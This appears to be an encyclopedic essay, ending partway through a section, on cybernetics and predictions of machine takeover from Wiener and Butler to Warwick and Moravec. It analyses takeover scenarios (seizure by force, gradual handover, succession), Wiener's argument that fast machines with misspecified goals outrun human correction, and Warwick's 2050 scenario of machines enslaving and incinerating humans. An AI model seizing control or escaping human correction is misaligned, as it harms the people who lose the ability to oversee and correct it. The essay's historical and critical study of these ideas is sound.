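# Cybernetics and predictions of robot takeover since the 1990s

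## What is cybernetics, and what had it said about machines in control before 1990?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It took shape in the 1940s around the idea of feedback, using the measured result of one action to correct the next. Fifty years later a professor of cybernetics, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading in England, became one of the best-known scientists to predict that machines would rule people. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Hugo de Garis made related forecasts in the 1990s and early 2000s. They expected machines to outthink people within decades and then to rule, replace or absorb them.

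Such a forecast involves several questions, and each needs its own evidence. They are when machines will match people mentally, whether a takeover will follow, meaning that machines come to hold the decisive power over human affairs, and whether anyone could prevent it. These questions were already old in 1990. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, had used the tools of his field to work on the last of them thirty years earlier.

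### A loop that corrects itself

Suppose a room is at 16 degrees and its controller is set to 20. Every ten minutes the controller subtracts the thermometer reading from the target and warms or cools the room by half the difference. The first difference is 4 degrees, so the room warms by 2, to 18. The next two corrections bring it to 19 and then 19.5. If sunshine heats the room to 22, the difference becomes negative and the same rule cools it. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes it as a causal circle in which an action has an effect, and the effect prompts a new action that shrinks the remaining error. His examples are the household thermostat and James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine at a steady speed by adjusting a valve.

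If the rule stays the same but every thermometer reading is thirty minutes old, the controller goes on heating for half an hour after the room has reached 20, and the room climbs to 25. The temperature then falls to 14 before rising past 27. No part has broken, but the controller makes each correction half an hour too late.

The loop also has no way to check whether 20 was the right temperature, and a better thermometer would not change that. Somebody set the dial to 20, and the controller would hold the room at 45 just as accurately.

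These ideas came out of wartime gunnery. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and a goal. The two men developed this into a general claim with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since something must signal how far off the goal still is. On this account, an engineer can build a purpose into a machine. That made it natural to ask who chooses the purpose, and whether that person can still change it once the machine is running.

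Wiener came to see it as his duty to raise such questions in public. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described moving from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new techniques.

### Wiener's warning of 1960

Wiener (1960) made his fullest statement on control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*. He began by rejecting the comforting popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to features of the board, such as pieces gained or mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews the record of past games and works out which weights would have best fitted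 the won games. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, later confirmed this for the best-known case, a program by Arthur Samuel. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) rated it at the level of a good county player, far stronger than Samuel himself.

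From there Wiener made two arguments, the first of which concerns speed. A person who supervises a machine is part of a feedback loop, and a loop fails when its information arrives late, as in the example of the slow thermometer. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal about where his limbs are. An off switch is of little use to an operator who does not yet know that he needs to press it. Even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may understand it only after the machine has finished.

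Wiener's second argument was that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He pointed to old stories in which magic grants a wish literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice whose broom will not stop carrying water, or the couple in W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", who wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He also gave cases from his own century. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Military planners cannot train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

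The two arguments depend on each other because the danger Wiener described requires both a faulty purpose and a process too quick or too irreversible to interrupt. An operator who can step in at any moment can correct a badly stated goal, and speed is not a problem if the machine has exactly the right goal. The danger does not require a machine more intelligent than people. Wiener thought that machines already outperformed people at particular tasks without surpassing them in intelligence, and he expected the brain to stay superior at some level of reasoning for a long time. He gave no dates, except to pass on his friends' opinion that a machine would play master chess within 10 to 25 years.

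Wiener also made a stronger claim with weaker support. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Many clever Greek slaves, he reasoned, must have governed their Roman masters, and machines likewise come closer to dominance as they improve. But the Greek slaves had wishes of their own before they were enslaved. The argument about feedback does not explain where a machine would get such wishes, and several later forecasters had to supply an explanation.

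### Butler's rivals and Good's explosion

Wiener credited the idea of machine dominance to Samuel Butler, an English writer who was living in New Zealand when he first read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 Butler, writing as Cellarius, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He proposed that machines evolve as animals do, but through their usefulness to people instead of natural selection. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so machines develop far faster than any living thing. Eventually, he wrote, machines would receive a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect has been to humanity, and people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people.

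Butler thought that the machines would keep humans as livestock and treat them well, because they would depend on people for repair and reproduction. He nonetheless called for the destruction of every machine. His tone is mock-solemn (he regrets that a fertile union between two steam engines still seems remote), so it is hard to tell how much he meant, but his last argument is serious enough. He wrote that if readers object that modern life makes destroying the machines impossible, they prove that their servitude has begun. This argument rests entirely on human dependence and does not require any machine to resist.

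By the 1950s mathematicians were saying similar things without irony. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's view in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. It also quotes the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which people handed all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good left open whether this would bring utopia or extermination, and thought it most important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In a 1965 paper he named the process an "intelligence explosion" and called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Wiener had worried about machines that were merely fast, and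 Good added a reason to think that they would surpass human intelligence.

### What researchers thought in 1972

Michie reported a 1972 opinion poll that gives some evidence of how widely people in the field shared these worries. It covered sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most of the scientists also expected success in machine intelligence to enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it wither, so a fair number must have seen both great benefit and real danger in the research.

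Another question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Müller and Bostrom (2016) took these values from Michie's graph in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They present these as percentages, but the total is only 62, so the values may be head counts. If they are, 37 of 62 scientists expected such a system by about 2022.

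The poll is weak evidence. Michie did not say how the sixty-seven were chosen or how many of them answered the takeover question, so "about half" could mean half of sixty people or half of twenty. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that his article also leaves it unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell's archival research in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023) largely settles that question. In June 1972 Michie gathered ten men, nearly all from machine intelligence research and the computer industry, at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. He gave them a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last, and the sixty-seven later received the same one.

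Powell also shows that the timing was awkward, because a government-commissioned review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving British money away from robot building, and Michie's own laboratory stood to lose. The Serbelloni meeting started out as a discussion of threats alone, but by the end its agenda also covered benefits. The group listed dangers in some detail, including the "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", and then signed a conclusion that committed nobody to any action. The poll therefore records the opinion of people with a stake in the answer. Still, a large minority of the specialists who answered thought the risk of takeover was substantial or worse, so the worry was not limited to novelists.

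### Force, handover and succession

Michie's question put everything under the one word "takeover", and the scientists who answered may have had quite different events in mind.

In the kind of takeover familiar from fiction, machines seize control by force. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots grow in power and kill all humans but one. Such a takeover requires machines that have goals in conflict with human survival and the physical means to win.

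Gradual handover requires neither. People pass decisions to machines one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. The Serbelloni group worried about cities whose telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banks would run on computer networks, and Michie warned that the inhabitants could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. Competition could speed up the process. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints a 1966 passage in which a writer named Cade argued that a nation that let a superior machine make its policy would soon dominate the others. Cade concluded that every major nation would have to choose between surrendering control to its own machines and submitting to a rival that had already done so.

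Succession is the replacement of humanity by machines as the leading form of intelligence, which could happen by force or by handover. It is distinctive because some people welcome it, as parents welcome children who outdo them. Moravec would become the best known of these people. Good saw a difficulty as early as 1970. If the machines that outlived humanity were not conscious, he wrote, their society might be complex and interesting but still pointless, because no one would be there to be interested.

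The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A robot's inability to climb stairs is evidence against an armed uprising in the near future, but it is very little help in judging whether banks and ministries will leave their decisions to software.

### From cybernetics to AI, and into the 1990s

By the time of Michie's poll, artificial intelligence had taken the lead from cybernetics. John McCarthy, an American computer scientist, had introduced the name "artificial intelligence" for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and he later wrote that he chose it partly to avoid association with cybernetics and with Wiener. The fields also disagreed about what intelligence requires. Michie listed seven abilities that a working artificial intelligence should have, including forming an internal picture of its surroundings, making plans, recovering when a plan fails, and learning general lessons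 from experience. He then applied the list to the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, a major success of automatic control. The computer had only one of the seven, the ability to sample its surroundings and switch course accordingly. Its surroundings were simple enough to describe with a few equations, and it could not have handled a trip to the tobacconist and back with blocked stairs and locked doors on the way.

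Researchers who thought like this saw feedback as one component of intelligence and found the interesting problems in programs that reasoned with symbols. Research money in the United States largely went to their work. Cybernetics dispersed into control engineering, neuroscience and management theory, and few universities kept the name. Reading was one of them, and Warwick held his chair in its Department of Cybernetics. The department taught control engineering and robotics side by side, so its staff still worked with sensors, motors and feedback when much of AI focused on logic.

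Cheaper computing and progress in computer chess helped make the old questions look more urgent in the 1990s. In the late 1970s a machine that ran about a million instructions per second cost more than $100,000. By the mid-1990s an ordinary home computer ran roughly a hundred times as many for two or three thousand dollars. A chess program first reached master strength in 1983, within the 25 years that Wiener's friends had predicted, and in May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Deep Blue still used the method that Turing and the American engineer Claude Shannon had worked out around 1950, which was to look ahead as far as practicable, score the resulting positions, and assume that each side picks its best move. The biggest change was speed, along with special chips and a great deal of chess knowledge. The match therefore supported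 forecasters who tied machine intelligence to computing power, though only for a game with fixed rules and nothing hidden from either player.

Robots had also left the laboratory. Michie wrote in 1973 that a fully autonomous Mars rover would need all seven abilities on his list. Sojourner, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in July 1997, fell far short of that. Operators on Earth chose its destinations, but it used a small onboard computer to find its way around rocks and correct its course.

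The internet grew from a few hundred thousand connected computers in 1990 to tens of millions by the end of the decade. Banks, telephone companies and power utilities came to depend on computer networks much like those the Serbelloni group had listed in 1972. The group had expected AI to add planning and decision-making to these networks, but people still did most of that work.

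## What did Kevin Warwick predict, and what did his robots show?

In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article for Times Higher Education, Warwick wrote that even intelligent networks with no physical reach could end up running banks, the stock exchange and trade. He was more worried about networks that also controlled missiles and pilotless aircraft. He warned that once machines became about as intelligent as humans, people should be ready for "a life of slavery".

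The article appeared on 7 March 1997, the day after the London publisher Century published his book *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. *In the Mind of the Machine* followed in 1998. Andrew (1999), in a review of the same title in the journal *Kybernetes*, called it a slightly revised version of the first book.

Warwick described his career to Abram (2019) in an oral history interview, *Professor Kevin Warwick*. He left school at sixteen, spent six years as a telephone apprentice and technician, and took a degree in electrical engineering at Aston University. At Imperial College London he did doctoral research on computer control, including how to keep a heating system or a robot stable. At Newcastle University in the early 1980s he worked on a robot that would scan a pot of mixed parts, select a bolt or screw, and pick it up. He moved to Reading in 1988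 as professor and head of a department with about seven academics and too few students.

Warwick also told Abram that he had never expected machine intelligence to resemble the human kind. He reasoned that a robot, like a cow or a spider, is intelligent in its own way. His forecasts therefore did not require machines to think or feel as people do, which let him avoid some old philosophical disputes. But Andrew pointed out that for most of the book Warwick equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it close to a tautology that more intelligent machines would rule.

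### The world of 2050

"In the Year 2050", the second chapter of the 1998 book, describes a world that machines already control. One reader, Fehlinger (1999), typed out long extracts for an internet mailing list in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*. In these extracts, machines keep many humans as general labourers, because people can follow simple orders, cross rough ground and climb into awkward spaces. The machines castrate the labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers start work at age 12, work almost sixteen hours a day and sleep in camps with just enough heat to keep them alive. Most are worn out by 27 or 28, when the machines send them to an incinerator. A few wild humans survive, mostly underground, where they hide from occasional gassings.

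Warwick based the scenario on an analogy with farming. Humans are "animals after all", he wrote, and the machines treat them much as humans treat other animals, keeping the useful ones and disposing of the rest. The analogy oddly requires that machines able to govern the planet still find it worthwhile to feed and guard people for their ability to climb over rubble.

It is hard to tell how literally Warwick meant this prediction. Andrew described the chapter as a "worst-case" scenario and reported that a later chapter went further, with machines that might hunt people for sport or stage gladiatorial combats. Fehlinger's extracts do not include this qualification and end with "So this is the picture of the world in 2050", but they may omit nearby caveats.

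### His dates, and who gave them

Several other dates were attributed to Warwick in the 1990s, mostly in other people's wording. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995), a report in the Independent dated 11 September, covered a talk Warwick gave to the British Association, which holds a yearly science meeting. The publisher advertised *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) with a much shorter timetable, and *Professor cyborg*, a 1999 Salon interview, gave yet another.

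| Year | Forecast | Implied date | Whose wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A computer matches some human thinking abilities within 50 years | By 2045 | Connor's paraphrase |
| 1995 | Machines could begin to take over by the end of the next century | By 2100 | Connor's paraphrase |
| 1997 | Robots "could be as intelligent as humans" in 10 years | 2007 | Publisher's advertising for *March of the Machines* |
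| 1997 | Machines reach an intelligence comparable to that of humans in the "not too distant future" | None | Warwick's own article |
| 1998 | Machines rule and keep people as labourers | 2050 | Warwick's own book, as typed out by Fehlinger |
| 1999 | Computer brains have roughly the power of human brains in 20 to 30 years | 2019 to 2029 | Salon's paraphrase |

The most striking date, 2007, is the least clearly Warwick's own. It comes from advertising copy for a book, and another version of the 1997 advertising gave a range of ten to fifty years for robots to become more intelligent than humans. Warwick gave no number in the article he signed that same week. The only year in the table that comes from his own words is 2050, which is the setting for a story.

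The forecasts also refer to different achievements. Matching some human thinking abilities is a modest one, and Warwick told the 1995 meeting that chess machines could already beat some of the best players in the world. Salon reported, roughly, a forecast of computing power equal to a brain's, but a machine could have that power and lack the programs to use it. Only the advertising and the Times Higher Education article refer to machines as intelligent as people in general, and neither explains how to measure that.

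The dates also fit together poorly. If the labourers incinerated in 2050 are 28 and the machines selected them at birth, the machines were already choosing among newborns in about 2022. That is compatible with the advertised ten years, but hard to reconcile with a takeover that might only begin towards 2100. Warwick probably chose 2050 as a round number and did not work backwards from it.

His confidence varied. In 1995 he said that a new form of life was possible and that it would be crazy to rule it out, adding, "Even if we don't get there, we'll get bloody close." In 1997 he said machines were certain to become more and more intelligent, and wrote that human dominance would end before long. In 1999 he told Salon that something would eventually surpass humans and that it would "more than likely" be machines.

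### How the Reading robots learned

Warwick could show audiences a set of small wheeled robots called the Seven Dwarfs. Andrew wrote that Warwick's department had built several generations of them. They avoided obstacles, looked for a recharging station when necessary and improved with practice. Later versions exchanged simple signals, and the researchers also tried improving the robots automatically over successive generations, in imitation of natural evolution.

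Kelly and Keating (1996) describe the learning method in detail in *Shared experience learning on a pair of autonomous mobile robots*. Each robot had three sets of ultrasonic sonar, facing forward, front-left and front-right, which detected objects from the echoes of sounds too high for people to hear. The program sorted the readings into five circumstances: nothing near, a distant obstacle on the left or on the right, and a close obstacle on the left or on the right. Each of the robot's two motors could run forwards, run backwards or stop, so the robot had nine possible actions.

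For each circumstance, the robot stored a probability of taking each of the nine actions, 45 numbers in all. It identified its circumstance, used these probabilities to pick an action at random, and ran its motors for a short time. The program counted the action as a success if the robot went forward when nothing was in range, or got further away from an object that was fairly near. The robot learned because the program then raised the probability of an action that had succeeded and lowered the probability of one that had failed.

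Suppose a robot starts with no preferences, so each action has a probability of about 11 per cent. It meets a wall close on its left and happens to run both motors forwards. The wall gets closer, so the program makes that choice less likely the next time a wall is close on the left. Another time, the robot happens to reverse, the distance grows, and the probability of reversing rises to, say, 15 per cent. The robot now reverses more often in that situation, so the program has more chances to reward that choice. After enough trials, the robot reliably keeps clear of walls.

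The engineers decided what counted as success, which circumstances the robot could tell apart and what it could do in response. They left the robot to find out for itself which way to move to succeed.

Sharing experience required only a small addition. After a trial, one robot radioed the circumstance, the action and the score to the other. The receiving robot then changed its own probabilities as if it had made the trial itself, as Kelly explains in his doctoral thesis at Reading, *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*. Kelly and Keating found that shared learning was faster and more robust than individual learning. It also tolerated a higher learning rate, meaning that each trial could change the probabilities more. A lone robot could not take such large steps because its measurements were noisy and one misleading echo could undo much of its learning.

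In *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly, Keating and Warwick, 1997), two robots learned at the same time, but only one received the other's experiences. That robot learned more quickly and robustly than the other. In *Increased learning rates through the sharing of experiences* (Kelly and Keating, 1998), groups of two or four robots all shared experiences with one another, and the groups of four learned faster and with more repeatable results than the groups of two.

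In his thesis, Kelly found that a mixture of reward and punishment worked best, and that reward alone worked much better than punishment alone. This makes sense because the robots had nine possible actions, so a robot that learned one was bad still had eight to choose from. Kelly also studied flocking, using an infrared system that let the robots locate one another. Robots without a leader or a destination clumped together, "since they have no motive to go anywhere". They moved as a flock only when he introduced changing leaders.

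In Warwick's best-known demonstration, in 1998, a robot in Reading learned to drive around its pen and then trained a robot in Buffalo, New York, to do the same over the internet. The demonstration earned a place in the *Guinness Book of Records*. Warwick told Salon that it was "a fairly simple demonstration" that robots learn and adapt and are not confined to what people program them to do.

### How far the evidence reaches

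The experiments support that last point. Wiener had made it in 1960, using the example of a checkers program that could beat its author, and the Reading group repeated it with machines that had to cope with real walls and unreliable sensors. The engineers might not know in advance which action a robot would settle on, but they could have listed all nine possible actions.

Warwick drew a more serious conclusion from robot learning in his interview with Abram. A robot may draw different lessons than a person from the same surroundings because it has different senses. If an army let a weapon learn for itself who its friends and enemies were, the weapon might classify its owners as enemies. Warwick stressed that a fairly simple machine could make this mistake. His argument is good, and it does not depend on any forecast of when machines will match people.

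The results on sharing also point to a real advantage of machines. The robots in Reading learned directly from each other's trials, whereas a person who has learned to ride a bicycle cannot pass the skill on to a friend, who has to practise too.

Getting from these results to a human-level machine, on any of the definitions in Warwick's forecasts, is much harder. The learning rule kept a separate set of probabilities for every circumstance, and the number of circumstances multiplies as a robot senses more of the world. A robot with twenty sensors, each with three possible readings, could meet 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations and would have to try out actions in each. Four robots that pool their experience collect it roughly four times as fast as one, which makes almost no difference to a problem of that size. To go further, a machine has to apply what it learned in one situation to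 others it has never met, and a rule that treats every circumstance separately cannot do that.

Success at avoiding walls is also unusually easy to measure, because a robot can detect within moments whether an obstacle has come closer. A person who chooses a career or negotiates a treaty may wait years to find out how well it went, and even then may not know which decision was responsible.

The publishers claimed much more than the experiments showed. In 1997 they advertised Warwick's robots as having "the brain power of a wasp" and promised the brain power of a cat soon, though a wasp can fly, hunt and find its way back to its nest. The publisher of the 2004 reissue of *March of the Machines* claimed that his robots "communicate in their own language" and "behave as they wish with regard to human beings". In the shared-learning experiments, the robots communicated a three-item message about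 walls and motors, and their behaviour followed from two scoring rules, neither of which involved human beings.

Reviewers noticed the gap between Warwick's robots and his forecast. Andrew, a friendly reviewer, thought that building physical robots could yield insights that computer simulations miss, because programmers easily assume a world more uniform than the real one. The Seven Dwarfs were primitive, but they gave him "some feeling" for how machines might evolve into a threat. He acknowledged that Warwick admitted an enormous gulf between these robots and machines that could challenge people, but thought Warwick still underestimated how much more flexible and powerful biological adaptation was than anything machines had yet shown. He judged that Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting an imminent and deliberate takeover, though he took seriously the danger that intelligent machines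 would speed people towards disasters of their own making.

John Durant, who reviewed the 1997 book for the New Statesman, objected to the way Warwick described machines. Warwick wrote that Deep Blue had let Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing in the first game that it was the better player. A program that searches for the highest-scoring move would not lose a match on purpose, and Durant could not tell how seriously Warwick meant the remark. It is also unclear how seriously Warwick meant his descriptions of the Reading robots, because words such as "teach" and "wish" make a table of probabilities sound much more like a person than it is.

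Warwick's standing among AI researchers became a public issue in December 2000, when he was about to give the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a well-known series for children. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, protested on behalf of the committee of Britain's largest AI society. The committee wrote that Warwick's opinions were in many respects far from the majority view in AI, and that its members refrained from long-term predictions. It cited no survey and did not discuss the learning experiments. The protest is therefore good evidence of how one professional body regarded Warwick, but it does not assess the quality of his evidence.

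### What he said later

Warwick held to the warning in the following decades. Imanol R.H. (2012), in *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*, an interview for a Spanish environmental news site, asked him whether a future like that of the *Terminator* films was possible. He replied that it was, without doubt. He said he could see only a catastrophic outcome if intelligent machines acted independently of people, and that it was just a matter of time. He hoped that people would avoid this by joining themselves to technology. He believed that a gradual handover had already happened in London finance, for example, where workers spent their days in front of five or six screens while machines decided and carried out nearly all the transactions. In his view, these workers were serving the machines.

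In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics*, a book chapter from about 2013, Warwick describes a wheeled robot steered by living brain cells. His group took neurons from the cortex of unborn rats and grew 100,000 to 150,000 of them on a grid of 64 electrodes. They then looked for a reliably connected pair of electrodes, where the cells at the second responded to more than 60 per cent of the pulses at the first but to no more than 20 per cent of those from anywhere else. When the robot's sonar detected a wall, the equipment sent a pulse to the first electrode. If activity appeared at the second, the robot turned.

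The robot got better at avoiding walls, apparently because frequently used connections grew stronger. It also sometimes failed to turn, or turned when there was no wall. Warwick asked whether the cells might be deciding differently on purpose in those cases, and answered, "We cannot tell but merely guess." A simpler reading is that the cells worked largely as an unreliable relay, since the researchers had chosen the connection and decided that activity at one end of it would mean "turn".

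Warwick nevertheless predicts in the chapter that people will "shortly witness thinking robots with brains not too dissimilar to those of humans". He based this on the number of cells. He expected three-dimensional cultures to reach about 30 million neurons and thought it realistic that cultures would grow to billions within a few years. He put the human brain at 100 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times the size of the cultures he had. Even a culture as large as a human brain would need an organised structure and a great deal of experience before it could think like a person, and he did not explain where these would come from.

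In 2013 he made a similar forecast, suggesting that it might be possible to build a robot with a brain the size of a human one within perhaps 10 to 15 years. When OpenMind reminded him of this in a 2019 interview, *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*, Warwick answered that nobody had yet built such a brain, either from living cells or from electronics, but that AI had advanced tremendously, particularly in commercial use. He offered no new date, but still thought that an AI at human level would "shoot ahead" within a few years and might not put up with people who made stupid decisions and remained in charge. If machines came to make the decisions, he said, "We may not even be around, as a result of that."

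## How did Hans Moravec work out when machines would match people?

Moravec published his arithmetic and revised it over more than twenty years, so a reader can check each step, whereas Warwick rarely explained how he reached his dates. Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the work of one well-understood piece of the nervous system, then scaled the result up to a whole brain. He used the long fall in computing prices to work out when a computer that powerful would become cheap.

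In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for Scientific American, Moravec described the human-level machine he had in mind as a freely moving robot with the intellectual capabilities of a human being. His calculation gives a date only for the robot's computer.

### From the retina to the brain

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides sensing light, it detects motion and edges, where light areas meet dark ones, and it reports both to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and Moravec had spent years writing programs that did similar work on television pictures. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he put the cost of detecting one edge or movement at about 100 computer instructions. The retina makes about a million detections ten times a second, so a computer that copies it needs

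1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ operations per second (ops).

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ ops for the whole brain. In *Robot* (1998), he scaled by volume instead. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ ops. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that an animal needs about the same resources to grow and feed two small neurons as one twice the size, so evolution should have maximised computing per cubic centimetre rather than per cell.

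Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is much less reliable than estimating the retina's own computing power. Moravec's 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. That ratio of 1,000 would put the brain at 10¹² ops, a hundredth of his figure. (The 1988 estimate implies a ratio of 10,000, so he presumably used different counts then.) The result also depends on which part of the retina is measured. In 1999 he counted only the layer of image-processing cells, which is a tenth of a millimetre thick, and left out the rest of the half-millimetre retina, which is mostly light sensors. Using the full thickness would have cut the brain estimate to about a fifth. His paper *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) calls the scaling step "a risky extrapolation" that must serve until something better emerges.

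Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina was representative of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that the retina is flat, regular and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute far more for its size. He made his own estimate from the cortex, assuming 10⁸ groups of about 100 neurons, with each group linked to 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

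Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical and said he would use another structure if he knew of a convincing computer equivalent. He thought relying on the retina could make his estimate either too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed the retina's circuits unusually tightly. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, so better designs may have evolved there. He rejected Sandberg's way of counting because a clumsy circuit can use many signals to produce a simple result.

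Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² ops. That was one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain, yet Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess, and he concluded that the result supported his estimate. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If he had estimated the brain at 10¹⁶ ops, he would have needed an efficiency of about 1 in 3,000, which would have been just as hard to rule out.

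### From the brain to a date

To predict the year, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. After the Second World War, the amount doubled about every two years. The doubling time shrank to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the 1990s. He extended the curve and concluded that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ ops before 2030.

Moravec considered price as important as computing power. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain, and he expected their successors to pass it in about ten years. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

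He had not always assumed such a thrifty buyer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec looked back at how his forecast had changed.

| Forecast | Brain estimate | How he got it | Machine he assumed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² ops | Compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
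| 1988 | 10¹³ ops | Scaled up the retina by neuron count | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ ops | Scaled up the retina by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The 1974 plan required a national effort like the Apollo Moon programme. In his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec still held that ten years would be enough. By the end of the decade he saw that no such project was coming, and he thought a supercomputer might match a person in about 20 years if AI received as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. He had given up on that prospect too by the mid-1980s.

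Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's expected date became about 45 years later, although his estimate of the brain's computing power rose only 100-fold. In 1974 he had charted the cost of transistors as falling 100-fold every decade. At that rate, the higher brain estimate explains only ten years of the delay. Lowering the machine's price from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a several-million-fold change, explains about thirty more. Most of the delay therefore came from assuming that the buyer would be an ordinary household instead of a government. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised the brain estimate tenfold and cut the price tenfold, which should have added ten years, but the date hardly moved because new data showed that computing prices had begun to fall faster.

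In *Mind Children*, Moravec forecast when human-level hardware would arrive, giving a range of years and a price. A popular summary of the book leaves out the price and says he predicted machines with human-level intelligence within 40 years, or by 2028.

Moravec's date changes relatively little even if his estimate of the brain's computing power is far off. If the cost of computing falls 100-fold in a decade, it falls tenfold in five years. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date is therefore only five years later. Sandberg's figure, which is 100 times as large as Moravec's, delays it by ten years. The delay in years is 5 × log₁₀ of the factor by which Moravec's estimate is too low.

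A change in the rate of progress has a much larger effect. In 1999 a typical personal computer fell short of the brain estimate by a factor of about a million, or 20 doublings. If computing power doubles every 12 months, closing that gap takes until 2019. At 18 months it takes until 2029, and at 24 months until 2039. Moravec's chart contained all three rates. In *Rise of the Robots* he gave 30 or 40 years, a more cautious estimate than the 20 years implied by the fastest rate.

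Moravec knew that semiconductor engineers were warning that miniaturisation would soon end. He replied that they had said the same in the mid-1970s, and that companies had then brought out solutions that had been in research laboratories for years. This is a reason to distrust such warnings, but it does not guarantee any particular doubling time for the next thirty years.

### Computing power or better programs?

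Moravec had begun arguing that computing power was important as a doctoral student under John McCarthy at Stanford. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec remembered him joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

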